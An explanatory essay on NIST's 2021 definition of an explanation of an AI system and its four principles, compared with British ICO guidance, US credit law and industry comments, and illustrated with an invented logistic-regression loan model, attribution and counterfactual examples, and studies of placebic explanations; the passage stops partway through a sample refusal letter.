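# What counts as an explanation of an AI system: NIST's definition and its rivals

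## The NIST report and the terms it relies on

In 2021, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopted a definition of an explanation of an AI system as "the evidence, support, or reasoning related to a system's output or process". Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) wrote it in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* as a working definition for explainable AI, the field that tries to make automated systems intelligible to people. The definition is deliberately broad. It covers a letter telling a loan applicant why the bank refused her and, on a plain reading, a technical file about the data behind the bank's scoring model. Neither has to be correct or easy to follow to qualify, because Phillips and colleagues treat correctness and intelligibility as separate requirements. Standards bodies, philosophers, psychologists and software engineers have defined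 explanation in other ways, and some of their definitions would exclude the file, or a letter that gave the wrong reason.

### Why people ask for explanations

Phillips and colleagues begin with the story of one co-author's father, who had cancer. His oncologist described the disease, went through the options and answered his questions, and as a result he trusted the treatment. Software now contributes to diagnoses, loan decisions and jail sentences, and the people affected want roughly the same kind of explanation. Those who suspect a system of bias have a further reason to want one, since it is hard to contest a decision without knowing what went into it.

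Developers also ask for explanations, but for other purposes. When NIST announced the draft report in August 2020, it gave the example of a loan decision. A software designer might want the reasons for the decision in order to improve the system. The applicant might want to know why the lender turned her down or, if it approved her, how to keep her good credit rating.

A US lender that refuses credit must explain the decision by giving its principal reasons. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires those reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". This wording appears in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), guidance on refusal notices from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which administers the rule. The CFPB has since archived the circular, and it amended Regulation B in April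 2026. *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cooley, does not list the duty to give reasons among the changes.

European judges have looked more closely at what the refused person must be able to do with an explanation. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a Court of Justice of the European Union press release on one of its judgments, describes a dispute over a phone contract worth €10 a month. An Austrian operator had refused the contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated the customer's credit as insufficient. The court held that the customer had a right to a description of the procedure and principles actually applied, clear enough to show which personal data the assessment had used and how. Handing over the algorithm would not be enough, but it might be appropriate to tell the customer how far different data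 would have changed the result.

### How NIST came to define the term

NIST describes itself as a nonregulatory agency that works on measurement science, standards and technology (*Plan Outlines Priorities for Federal Agency Engagement in AI Standards Development*, news release, August 2019). In February 2019, an executive order directed it to plan the federal government's part in setting technical standards for AI. The resulting plan, *U.S. Leadership in AI* (2019), lists explainability among the properties that standards for trustworthy AI should cover, along with accuracy, safety, security and others, and calls for metrics for all of them.

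In its plan, NIST judged that standards for explainability were still in their formative stages and would benefit from research first, and it warned that premature standards can impede innovation. The plan also includes a comment on algorithmic transparency from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, which argued that if the law requires transparency but no standard defines it or shows how to measure it, nobody can objectively judge whether a system complies. The same difficulty applies to a duty to explain. In NIST's announcement, Jonathon Phillips, the report's first author, doubted that anyone yet knew the right benchmarks for explainability. The final report describes its principles as a roadmap for later measurement and attaches no scoring method to the definition.

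Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2020) published the first version, *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Draft)*, in August 2020. NIST invited responses until 15 October in its *Call for Comments on Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2020). *Comments Received on Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* lists more than fifty people and organisations, including Google, Microsoft, Bank of America, the credit bureau TransUnion, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. NIST then held a virtual workshop on 26–28 January 2021, which drew 920 registrations and 563 attendees. Panellists stressed the need to understand who is explaining what to whom, and participants in the smaller sessions wanted a common taxonomy.

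Phillips and colleagues published the final version on 29 September 2021 as NIST Interagency or Internal Report 8312 (NISTIR 8312). They widened the first principle to cover processes as well as outputs. The draft version had covered only outputs, according to the summary in Inside Global Tech's *AI Standards Update* (2020).

The report is guidance and has no legal force. A bank would break no rule by ignoring NISTIR 8312; its obligations come from credit law. NIST issues its standards for the federal government in a separate series, the Federal Information Processing Standards, and its catalogue page, *Publications*, describes the interagency and internal reports as "reports of research findings". Phillips and colleagues also grant that some AI systems may not require explanations, and they address their principles to systems that are intended or required to be explainable.

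The report also did not settle the vocabulary, even within NIST, whose later AI risk framework describes explainability in different words. On *AI Research* (2020), a project page it no longer updates, NIST said it ultimately intended to write a "metrologist's guide" that would address the field's confusing terminology.

### The three definitions and the four principles

Phillips and colleagues define three terms before stating any principles. The first is explanation, whose definition is quoted above. The second is output, which means either the outcome of a system's task or the action the system takes in performing it. For a loan application, the output is a decision to approve or deny. For a film recommender it could be a list of titles, and for an automated car it could be the driving itself.

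The third term, process, refers to "the procedures, design, and system workflow which underlie the system". NIST includes documentation, information about the data used to develop the system or stored in it, and related knowledge about the system. This is much broader than the system's decision process, the steps and criteria by which it turns one application into one decision. A bank could describe its process in NIST's sense at length, with dates, data sources and the names of the responsible teams, without helping a refused applicant understand her own case.

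The four principles then set out what Phillips and colleagues want from an explainable system:

- Explanation: the system delivers or contains evidence or reasons for its outputs, its processes or both.
- Meaningful: the people for whom the explanation is intended can understand it.
- Explanation Accuracy: the explanation correctly reflects the reason for the output, or accurately reflects the system's process.
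- Knowledge Limits: the system operates only under the conditions for which its builders designed it, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

The Explanation principle requires only that some explanation exist. NIST acknowledges that a system could satisfy it with an explanation that was false, unreadable or useless. The Meaningful principle requires that the explanation be understandable to the particular people who will receive it, so the same text can be meaningful to an engineer but not to a customer. Explanation Accuracy requires that the explanation be true of the system. It is distinct from decision accuracy, which is whether the system's answer was right. For example, a lender's model can refuse someone who would have repaid the loan, and the lender can still report correctly why the model refused.

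Knowledge Limits fits a little awkwardly with the other principles, because its wording governs when a system should answer at all, although Phillips and colleagues present it as a property of explanations. Their example is a classifier of bird species that is given a picture of an apple. The system could reply that it found no bird and so cannot name a species, which they count as both an answer and an explanation. They also consider a photograph of a bird that is too blurred to identify, where the system's confidence falls below an internal threshold, for which the report gives no figure.

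### A small loan model

The following model is invented. No bank uses it, and the weights are round numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. It takes three facts about an applicant and combines them into a score, z:

z = −2 + 0.5 × income (in $10,000s) − 0.8 × missed payments + 0.2 × years of credit history

A second formula turns the score into an approval probability between 0 and 1:

probability = 1/(1 + e^−z)

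The bank approves when the probability is 0.5 or more, which happens exactly when z is zero or more. Statisticians call a model of this form a logistic regression.

Suppose an applicant earns $40,000, has missed one payment and has two years of credit history.

| Term | Applicant's value | Weight | Contribution to z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | – | – | −2.0 |
| Income (in $10,000s) | 4 | 0.5 | +2.0 |
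| Missed payments | 1 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Years of credit history | 2 | 0.2 | +0.4 |
| Total | | | −0.4 |

A score of −0.4 gives a probability of about 0.40, which is below the 0.5 cut-off, so the bank refuses the loan. In NIST's terms, the refusal is the output. The arithmetic in the table is the decision process for this one applicant. The process includes the formula, the cut-off, and any documentation the bank has of how it chose the weights and whose repayment records it used.

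The model also shows why someone might want the Knowledge Limits principle. An applicant with no income, no missed payments and forty years of credit history scores 6, which gives an approval probability above 0.99. The formula does not flag this case as unusual. If the bank had built the model on applicants with jobs, the principle would require the system to recognise that this person falls outside its design and to withhold the approval.

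### Readable models and explanations made afterwards

A self-interpretable model is one that people can read directly, so the model is its own explanation. The loan model is self-interpretable because anyone who can multiply can read it. Phillips and colleagues list decision trees and regression models, including logistic regression, among the most common kinds.

Such a model can yield both global and local explanations. A global explanation covers the model as a whole. Here it consists of the constant and the three weights, which are the same for every applicant. The weights show how each input changes the odds of approval, which are the probability of approval divided by the probability of refusal. Each extra $10,000 of income multiplies the odds by about 1.65, each missed payment by about 0.45, and each year of history by about 1.22. A local explanation covers a single decision or a limited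 set of decisions. The table above is a local explanation because it applies the weights to this applicant's figures.

Many systems are too large to read in this way. Some researchers hold that making a model readable makes its decisions less accurate, so a bank wanting the best predictions would have to accept an opaque model. Phillips and colleagues report that Rudin disputes this. She argues that readable models can often be as accurate as opaque ones, and that developers should avoid opaque models for high-stakes decisions unless they can show that no readable model is as accurate.

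When people cannot read a model, they can produce post-hoc explanations by analysing it after it has been built, often with separate software. Many of the methods need no access to the model's workings, provided the analyst can choose inputs and see the outputs. Suppose the bank kept its formula secret but let an outsider submit trial applications and see the probabilities. The outsider enters the refused applicant's details and gets 0.40, then raises the income to $50,000 and gets 0.52. The natural logarithm of the odds rises from −0.4 to 0.1, and the difference, 0.5, is the hidden weight on income. Two more trials, one changing the missed payments and one the years of history, give the other weights, and the outsider can then calculate the constant.

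The recovery is exact only because the hidden model is a logistic regression and the outsider guessed that it was. With a large neural network, the same procedure would give a simple model that imitates the network near one applicant but may be inaccurate further away. LIME, a widely used tool for local explanations, works this way. It queries the opaque model at points close to the case being explained, fits a readable model to the outputs, and reports how much each input feature contributed. A simpler model fitted to imitate another is called a surrogate, and a list of how much each feature contributed is called a feature attribution.

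Another common local explanation, the counterfactual, states a change in the input that would have changed the output. If the refused applicant had had an income of $48,000, with everything else the same, she would have scored exactly zero and the bank would have approved her. The bank would also have approved her if she had had no missed payment, because she would have scored 0.4. Phillips and colleagues note that a counterfactual explanation often gives just one such case even where several very different ones exist.

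Post-hoc explanations can also be global. An analyst can fit one surrogate to the behaviour of the whole system, or collect local explanations for many inputs and summarise them. A surrogate fitted to the whole system can also produce a local explanation for a single applicant, but that explanation describes how the surrogate reached a refusal, and the original model may have reached the same refusal in a different way.

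## What counts as evidence, support or reasoning

Phillips and colleagues do not define evidence, support and reasoning separately. They also do not treat them as fixed categories, since their short statement of the Explanation principle mentions only "evidence or reason(s)". Any one of the three is enough for an explanation, so the differences between them matter little. Still, each word has an ordinary meaning, and the refused loan gives an example of each.

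Evidence is information that bears on the output and that someone could check. The bank could show the applicant its record of her income, missed payments and credit history. If she has never missed a payment, she can see that the record is wrong.

Support is anything that makes the output more credible, even if it played no part in producing it. The bank might tell her that most earlier borrowers with similar figures fell behind on their repayments. That would support the refusal, although nobody looked up those borrowers to score her. Phillips and colleagues give a similar example in their summary of work by the computer scientist Zachary Lipton, where the explanation is that a bird is a cardinal because it resembles the cardinals in the training data. Lipton thought such explanations often fail to show precisely how a model works, but may still be useful.

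Reasoning is how the system gets from its inputs to its output. Here, it consists of the arithmetic that turned her figures into a score of −0.4 and the rule that a score below zero means refusal.

The readings overlap, since the earlier table of contributions is both evidence and reasoning. The phrase "related to" is loose too. The applicant's income added 2.0 to her score, which favoured approval, but it is still information related to the refusal. Some things fall outside the definition. The word "refused" alone is only the output, and an advertisement for savings accounts printed below it is unrelated to either the output or the process.

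### False and unreadable explanations

The Explanation principle applies whether or not the explanation is "correct, informative, or intelligible". Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, give an example from credit scoring in which the explanation cites "employment stability" although the model does not use it. If the bank wrote this to the refused applicant, the letter would be false, because the loan model has no input for employment. It would still offer a reason for the refusal, so under NIST's definition it would be an explanation, one that fails the separate principle of Explanation Accuracy. (Some philosophers hold that a false explanation is no explanation at all.)

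Suppose instead that the bank sent her the formula as a page of computer code. The page would be accurate, but she might not understand any of it. It would also be an explanation, but it would fail the Meaningful principle.

Martens and colleagues also still call such things explanations, and they list their possible flaws. An explanation may include every available input even though most had no effect on the decision. An approximate method may also mark different inputs as "important" when run twice on the same case.

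### Two correct lists of reasons

A decision can have more than one true and readable explanation. To say how much each input counted against the applicant, the bank has to compare her with a reference person. Suppose its average applicant, taking the median of each figure, earns $50,000, has missed no payments, has five years of credit history and scores 1.5, while its average approved applicant earns $70,000, has missed no payments, has four years of history and scores 2.3. For each input, the bank subtracts the reference person's figure from the refused applicant's and multiplies the difference by the input's weight. For income in the first comparison, this is 0.5 × (4 − 5) = −0.5.

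| Input | Compared with the average applicant | Compared with the average approved applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Income | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Missed payments | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Years of credit history | −0.6 | −0.4 |
| Total | −1.9 | −2.7 |

Each total equals the gap between her score of −0.4 and the reference person's score. Both lists are correct, but their main reasons differ. Relative to the average applicant, her missed payment lowered her score the most and her income the least. Relative to the average approved applicant, her income lowered it the most. If the bank gave only the two largest reasons, its letter would list her missed payment and short history under the first comparison, and her income and missed payment under the second.

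The table in the previous section was also an attribution. It in effect compared her with a person who had no income, no missed payments and no credit history, so it showed her income as a point in her favour.

SHAP, another widely used tool for local explanations, generalises this calculation to models that do more than add. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory, with the inputs as players and the model's output as their joint payoff. The analyst starts from the reference person, swaps in the applicant's values one at a time, and records how the output changes. The order of the swaps doesn't affect the score z, but it does affect the approval probability, because its formula is nonlinear. Starting from the average applicant, swapping in the missed payment first lowers the probability by about 15 percentage points, but swapping it in after the income lowers it by about 18. An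 input's Shapley value is the average change it produces over all possible orders.

The Shapley rule settles the order of the swaps but not the choice of reference person. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) notes that neither of two ways of picking reference applicants from those who passed follows from the rule. The paper also notes that an attribution may not give a reason. If an analyst treats all the data on a person's revolving credit as one input, a large attribution to it does not show whether the trouble was high utilisation, a high balance or a low limit.

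*Do not explain without context* (2021) works through a credit example with three reference groups: all customers, those who repaid and those who defaulted. The importance of each variable changed with the group, because each comparison answers a different question. According to *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), lenders commonly compare a refused applicant with someone at or near the best possible value on every input, though a median would arguably be more reasonable.

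US credit rules leave lenders some of this choice. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on refusal notices, describes two acceptable methods. A lender may pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for all applicants, or below the average for applicants at or slightly above the pass mark. Other methods are allowed if they give substantially similar results. The first list above uses the average for all applicants. The second list does not fit the other method, because a score of 2.3 is well above the pass mark. People who only just passed would be more similar to the refused applicant. If they averaged $40,000, no missed payments and one year of history, the attributions would be 0 for income, −0.8 for missed payments and +0.2 for history, and her missed payment would be the only reason left.

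### Three changes that would have reversed the refusal

A counterfactual explanation needs no reference person. The previous section gave two for this applicant, and the arithmetic behind them yields a third. She fell 0.4 short of the pass mark, and dividing 0.4 by the weight on an input gives the change she needed in that input alone:

- Income: 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8, or $8,000 more, which makes $48,000.
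- Credit history: 0.4 ÷ 0.2 = 2 more years, which makes four.
- Missed payments: 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = half a payment. Payments come whole, so she needed to have missed none.

Combinations of changes also work, such as an income of $44,000 with three years of credit history. Each change is sufficient and none is necessary. Which changes suffice also doesn't depend on the size of the attributions. Credit history had the smallest attribution in the comparison with approved applicants, yet two more years of it would have been enough.

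Sandra Wachter and colleagues proposed this form of explanation in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). In their example, a lender tells an applicant who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 that £45,000 would have secured it. They argued that several varied counterfactuals may often be more helpful than the single closest one. Closeness is also hard to measure in the loan model, because $8,000, two years and one payment have no common unit. Rudin, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), argues that a loan applicant should be told the change that she would consider easiest for her. The bank does not know which change that is. Someone expecting a pay rise would want to hear about income, while someone on a fixed salary might prefer to wait two years.

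Because there are several true answers, a lender can choose among them for its own benefit. Martens and colleagues imagine a lender that tells a woman she would have got the loan if she had earned more, been in her job longer and asked for less. This is true, but the lender leaves out that she would also have got the loan if she had been a man, which is the fact she would most need to contest the decision.

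### Formulas, sirens and storm warnings

Phillips and colleagues apply their definition to several things that few people would ordinarily call explanations, including self-interpretable models. Under the Explanation principle, a system may either deliver an explanation or contain one that someone can access, so the loan formula qualifies even if the bank never sends a letter. They do not specify who must have access, so the system would still qualify if only the bank's engineers could open the file and the applicant had no explanation.

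A siren can also be an explanation. Phillips and colleagues suggest that a particular pitch or pattern could indicate something about a system's status, and that a siren can reach people who are not paying attention. This works only if the signal's meaning is agreed in advance. Two short blasts are evidence of overheating to an operator who has learned that meaning, but not to a visitor who hasn't.

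Their storm example is a US National Weather Service alert, "Tornado Warning: Take Action!" They count "Take Action" as the alert and "Tornado Warning" as a simple explanation of it. They concede that this explanation might not be rated highly accurate, because it omits why forecasters issued the warning, but they think brevity is right when people have to move quickly. The words "Tornado Warning" explain the output only if the output is the instruction to act. If it is the warning itself, they repeat it without giving a reason for it.

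### When a system declines to answer

In their fuller statement of the Knowledge Limits principle, Phillips and colleagues add that the system identifies and declares the cases it should not answer. The declaration ties the principle to explanation. When the bird classifier is given the apple, it replies that it found no bird, which explains why it named no species. For the blurred photograph, their sample reply is that there is a bird in the image but the quality is too low to identify it. This is more useful than a bare refusal because the user knows to take a sharper picture.

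The two cases need different safeguards. A confidence threshold deals with the blurred bird. The bank could similarly send every application with an approval probability between 0.45 and 0.55 to a loan officer. An applicant like the refused one but with an income of $45,000 would have a probability of about 0.46, and the system could report that the application was too close to the cut-off for an automatic decision. The CFPB's commentary provides for such a "gray band". If staff then review the application and refuse it, the stated reasons must come from both the scoring and the review.

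The threshold would not catch the previous section's applicant with no income and forty years of credit history, because the formula rates that approval as almost certain. The bank would need to check separately whether an application resembles those it built the model for. In 2021 Phillips and colleagues knew of only limited work on developing and evaluating knowledge limits, and they left the subject out of their review of evaluation methods.

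An explanation can even make a system's limits harder to see. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) had language models write explanations of a program's forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use. Other runs of the same models acted as judges. When the inputs were unlike anything in the program's training data, judges given the explanations were less likely to flag the forecasts as unreliable. The experiment did not test people, and the models it used, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, are well behind current systems.

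### Empty explanations

An obvious objection to so broad a definition is that it admits explanations with no content. Suppose the bank writes: "We refused your application because our model calculated from your details that we should." This is phrased as a reason but gives no information about this refusal. It still satisfies the Explanation principle, which does not require an explanation to be informative. It also satisfies a loose reading of the other principles, because the applicant can understand it and it is true. It fails on a stricter reading. Phillips and colleagues say that a meaningful explanation should be relevant to the question and that an accurate one should reflect the reason for the output, and the bank's sentence meets neither requirement.

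Psychologists call such statements placebic explanations, or placebos. In the best-known experiment, which Ellen Langer and colleagues published in 1978, a researcher asked 120 people at a library copier to let her go first. When the request was small, 60% agreed if she gave no reason, 94% if she said she was in a rush, and 93% if she said she had to make copies, which was obvious.

In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested the idea on software. Thirty people in Munich used a mock nutrition app to plan meals for an imagined mother. Ten got no explanations, ten got placebos such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm", and ten got real explanations of how the app worked out calories and nutritional values and how certain it was.

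| Result, out of 10 people | No explanation | Placebo | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Agreed that they had understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Chose the recommended salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Eiband and colleagues found that more people claimed to understand the algorithm after the placebo explanation than after the real one. They had ten people in each group and reported the numbers without statistical tests. All the participants had an IT background, and very little was at stake.

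Later experiments have not reproduced this cleanly. Ooge, Kato and Verbert, in *Explaining Recommendations in E-Learning*, tested 37 pupils on a mathematics website that recommended exercises. Pupils in the placebo group were told only that the site's algorithm had calculated the recommendation. This did not raise trust significantly compared with no explanation, and most of them noticed that it was meaningless. But they accepted more recommendations than pupils given no explanation, so the placebo may have influenced their behavior without changing the trust they reported. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found an effect in the opposite direction. People who saw weak explanations of an image classifier underestimated its accuracy. These explanations were heatmaps, and people can see when a heatmap highlights the wrong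 part of a picture, whereas a bland sentence gives them nothing to object to.

In the largest of these studies, *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) asked 189 people to choose the best ages to start claiming US Social Security pensions. Participants practised on ten cases, then took a test on ten more without help. During practice, one group got no explanations. Another got placebos, for instance that claiming at 70 pays the most in the long run. A third got usable reasons, for instance that a person with a long lifespan should claim later to increase the monthly payments.

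The average error per choice on the test was 2.87 years with no explanation, 3.05 with placebos and 2.52 with usable reasons. The gap between usable reasons and placebos was statistically significant, and the placebo group did no better than the group with no explanation. Yet people were equally satisfied with the AI agent whether it gave them placebos or usable reasons. Placebos did not make people more satisfied with the practice session than no explanation did, although Shymanski and colleagues had expected them to. The researchers wrote all the explanations themselves, and these taught the pension rules, so the study tests teaching more than it tests explaining an opaque model.

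Together, the experiments support part of the objection. People sometimes rate an empty explanation as highly as a real one, although the experiments do not show that empty explanations reliably win trust. A lender therefore could not establish that its refusal letters were informative by asking customers whether they were satisfied. Lukassen and colleagues found something similar with language-model judges: the presence of an explanation alone raised the judges' confidence without improving their accuracy.

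### Why NIST kept the definition broad

Phillips and colleagues chose a "deliberately broad definition" to cover a large range of applications, because explanations will and should differ across systems and situations. A definition modelled on the refusal letter would have excluded the siren and the published formula.

It also helps to separate whether an explanation exists from whether it is good. If one bank sends no letter, another sends a letter that wrongly blames employment stability, and a third sends a page of code, the first has to write an explanation, the second has to correct one, and the third has to put one into plain language. If an explanation had to be true and clear to count as one, all three banks would be judged to have given none. That judgment would also be hard to make. An auditor can see that a letter gives a reason by reading it, but has to test the model to find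 out whether the reason is true, and in 2021 researchers were still developing measures for that.

The definition sets a very low bar when used alone. A vendor could quote it and truthfully claim that its product explains every decision, even if customers received only placebo explanations. US credit law deals with this problem more directly. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, it is "insufficient" for a lender to tell an applicant that she did not meet its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. The rule can list empty explanations because it covers one kind of decision, and lenders have a limited number of them to give. NIST was also writing for systems such as bird classifiers and storm alerts, and could hardly have drawn up such a list for every use.

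## The system's output and the system's process

The last few words of NIST's definition broaden it further by allowing an explanation to concern either a system's output or its process, which can be largely unrelated. For example, a file describing where the bank got its data would be the same whether the bank approved or refused the applicant.

### British guidance on explaining decisions

Phillips and colleagues define process with reference to British guidance, *Explaining decisions made with AI*. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, and the Alan Turing Institute, a national research institute for data science and AI, published it in May 2020. Its chapter *What goes into an explanation?* distinguishes process-based from outcome-based explanations. A process-based explanation shows that an organisation followed good governance and best practice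 when it designed and used a system. An outcome-based explanation clarifies the result of a particular decision in everyday language.

NIST's draft of August 2020 did not mention the ICO and Turing Institute's guidance. Two days after the draft came out, David Leslie, who had co-written the guidance, emailed NIST to ask whether this was an oversight (Leslie, 2020, *ICO/Turing Institute national UK guidance on AI explainability*). He thought the guidance might have "expanded and enriched" NIST's view. In January 2021 he spoke on a panel at NIST's workshop, where the panellists agreed that people need explanations at every stage of a system's life. The final report cites the guidance and recognises both process-based and outcome-based explanations. Leslie probably influenced this change, since NIST had said it expected to use the comments and the workshop in its revision, but NIST did not link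 the change to him.

The guidance names six types of explanation and divides each of them in two.

| Type | Process-based part | Outcome-based part |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale | How the organisation set up the system so that it could explain results | Why the system reached this result |
| Responsibility | Who manages each stage of design and use | How to ask a person to review the decision |
| Data | Where the training data came from and how staff checked it | Which data the system used for this decision |
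| Fairness | What the developers did to find and reduce bias | How the system treated similar people |
| Safety and performance | How the developers measured accuracy, reliability and security | Whether the system ran reliably for this decision |
| Impact | How the organisation considered the effects on people and society | What the decision means for this person |

The division is not always clear. The ICO concedes that a responsibility explanation is, strictly speaking, entirely process-based, but it lists the instructions for requesting a review under outcomes because people need them once they have a decision.

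*Explaining decisions made with AI* (Leslie and Briggs, 2021), a training workbook with the same title as the guidance, works through an imaginary case. A company receives hundreds of applications for each vacancy and wants an AI system to decide whom to interview. It plans to train the system on more than 6,000 applications from the past five years. The system would feed each decision into an automated email, which the hiring manager could personalise.

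The company could give a rejected candidate a process-based data explanation about those 6,000 applications. For example, it might tell her that its application process changed over the five years, so the older records may not match the newer ones. An outcome-based data explanation would list which of her own details the system used, such as her degree subject or the salary she asked for. She might also ask about fairness, because the workbook lists gender, race and ethnicity as possible inputs. A process-based answer could describe the company's tests for bias, and an outcome-based answer could tell her whether a similar candidate of a different gender or ethnicity would have got the same decision.

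The workbook provides checklists for responsibility, data and fairness only. A company could tick every box and tell the rejected candidate a great deal about the system without giving her a rationale explanation, an account of how her details counted against her. Leslie and Briggs advise organisations to prioritise rationale and responsibility in most cases, but they may have left rationale out to fit the exercise into a three-hour workshop.

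NIST kept the British distinction but changed its purpose. The ICO mainly wants organisations to justify a particular result to the person it affects, by showing that the people behind the system acted responsibly and by making the reasoning behind the result clear. Its guidance lets organisations choose which of the six types of explanation to give, but it treats process and outcome as two parts of one justification, whereas NIST's definition treats them as alternatives. NIST's definition also sets no standard of quality for the process, so a record of careless design counts as an explanation as much as a record of careful design does.

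### What changed between the draft and the final report

ComplexDiscovery's *NIST Proposes Four Principles for Explainable AI Systems* (2020) includes an extract from the draft that shows how much the wording later changed. The table paraphrases both versions.

| | Draft, August 2020 | Final report, September 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Key terms defined before the principles | Output | Explanation, output and process |
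| Output | The result of a query | The outcome of a task, or an action taken in performing it |
| Explanation | Systems deliver evidence or reasons for all outputs | A system delivers or contains evidence or reasons for outputs, processes or both |
| Meaningful | Individual users can understand the explanation | The intended consumers can understand it |
| Explanation Accuracy | The explanation reflects the process for generating the output | It reflects the reason for the output, the system's process or both |
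| Knowledge Limits | The system operates only under its design conditions or when confident enough | It operates only under its design conditions and when confident enough |

The change from "or" to "and" in Knowledge Limits matters for the applicant with no income and forty years of credit history. The loan model's near-certainty would have been enough for the system to approve him under the draft, but it is not enough under the final wording if the bank built the model only for people with jobs.

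NIST loosened the Explanation principle in three ways. It allowed a system to contain an explanation without delivering it, removed the word "all", and accepted a reason for the system's process instead of its output.

In its comments on NIST's draft, Google (2020) quoted the phrase "for all outputs" and urged NIST to separate explanations from outputs. It argued that it may be impossible to explain fully how a deep neural network produced a particular result, although people can still learn what they need to know about the system in general. Its example was GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights. A faithful account of how they all interacted to produce a sentence would be incomprehensible, and would take too much computation to produce for every sentence. The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI, 2020), a trade group, also doubted that every outcome needs an explanation.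 It asked NIST to drop the word "obligates" from its account of the principle and to add training data to it. The final report states what a system must supply "to be considered explainable", and its definition of process includes information about data.

NIST also changed how it classified explanations. The draft had five types, which Boggs (2020), commenting for the technology contractor Leidos, said looked more like purposes. The final report describes purposes and styles instead, though its abstract still refers to five categories. NIST did not act on Boggs's other objection, that the Explanation principle was weak because a system either passes or fails it. He suggested replacing it with "Completeness", the extent to which a system explains its decisions. A bank that gave reasons for nine refusals in ten would score higher on completeness than a bank that gave reasons for none, although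 both can pass under the final principle.

### Documentation without reasons

The bank that gives no reasons can meet NIST's definition by publishing a model card, a document that describes what a model is for, how well it performs and where it should not be used. Phillips and colleagues count model cards among "declarative" explanations, which people receive without being able to change the question.

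Suppose the bank publishes an accurate model card for the loan model and sends each refused applicant one word, "Refused". Under the draft the bank would have failed, because it gives no reason for its outputs. Under the final text the card is evidence related to the process, so it satisfies the Explanation principle. It also satisfies Explanation Accuracy, since it accurately reflects the process. If the bank names its regulator as the intended audience and the regulator understands the card, it is meaningful too. The bank has then met all three principles without giving anyone a reason for a decision. (It would still break US credit law.)

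The report contains some evidence that NIST did not intend this. Its abstract proposes that systems give reasons for "outcomes and processes", which would require both, and that explanations reflect how the system generated the output. Phillips and colleagues suggest that a system may be more explainable if it can give more than one type of explanation, so a system with only a model card would rank low. But the principle itself has "and/or", and its fuller statement refers to an outcome "or" a process. A vendor wanting to rely on documentation alone could cite either wording.

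Documentation can explain some things that the reasons for a single decision cannot. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Comments to NIST on Explainable AI Principles* (2021) describes a hypothetical image classifier trained on low-resolution summer photographs of cardinals and sharper winter photographs of a similar species. The classifier might then mistake a cardinal in the snow for the other species. A map of the pixels that influenced that mistake would probably highlight the snow, but only the record of the training photographs would show why the snow mattered.

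Microsoft (2020) agreed that such records are valuable but classed them differently. It defined explainability as the ability to justify a system's output, and traceability as the documentation of goals, design choices and assumptions. It treated both as parts of transparency. On this view, the bank with the model card has been transparent about its model but has not explained any of its refusals. NIST's later *Extended Outline* (2025), a plan for a standard on documenting AI models and the datasets behind them, similarly gives the purpose of the documentation as "transparency between AI stakeholders".

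The choice of wording affects whether a loan applicant can insist on a reason for her own refusal, and the commenters disagreed less about this than their vocabulary suggests. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2020) reminded NIST that the law already requires some explanation of each determination for certain decisions. Google, which had asked for the looser wording, accepted that systems reviewing loan applications may need to follow the principles more literally than film recommenders. The final text makes no such distinction, so the model card is enough for a lender as well as for a film site.

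The name "model card" doesn't guarantee much about the contents either. Developers often state that they follow the same proposal, a paper by Margaret Mitchell and others that lists suitable sections and details. Yet the published cards differ significantly in breadth and depth, according to *AI System Disclosures*, from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). For example, one bank's card could describe the borrowers in its training data at length, while another's could name only the model and its three inputs.

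### Three meanings of "process"

NIST's formal definition of "process" mostly covers design, documentation and data. Elsewhere in the report, Phillips and colleagues use the word more narrowly. There, a system's "process for generating its output" means its decision process, the steps from one input to one result. The formal definition also mentions procedures and workflow, and it refers to British guidance on how an organisation runs a system, including who is accountable and how people can object. So "process" can also mean the organisation's procedure around the model. It is unclear whether NIST meant to include this, because the report's introduction excludes "the system's usage during deployment" from the scope of the principles.

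The bank could explain the same refusal in each of these senses. The details below are as invented as the loan model. A letter based on the design and data record might read:

> We built our scoring model in 2023 from 12,000 loans that we made between 2016 and 2020. All the borrowers had jobs. The model uses income, missed payments and years of credit history. We tested it on 3,000 further loans before using it.

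This letter contains nothing about the applicant, so the bank could send it to people it approved. It would interest a regulator more than the applicant. The bank has repayment records only for people it lent to, so its 12,000 loans include nobody it turned away. If it used to refuse most people with short credit histories, the model has learned about such people only from the few who got loans. A reader can't tell from the letter whether this happened, but one who knows how the bank chose its data can ask.

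A letter describing the decision process would go through the arithmetic:

> Your score started at −2.0. Your income of $40,000 added 2.0, your two years of credit history added 0.4, and your missed payment subtracted 0.8. Your final score was −0.4, and we approve scores of zero or more.

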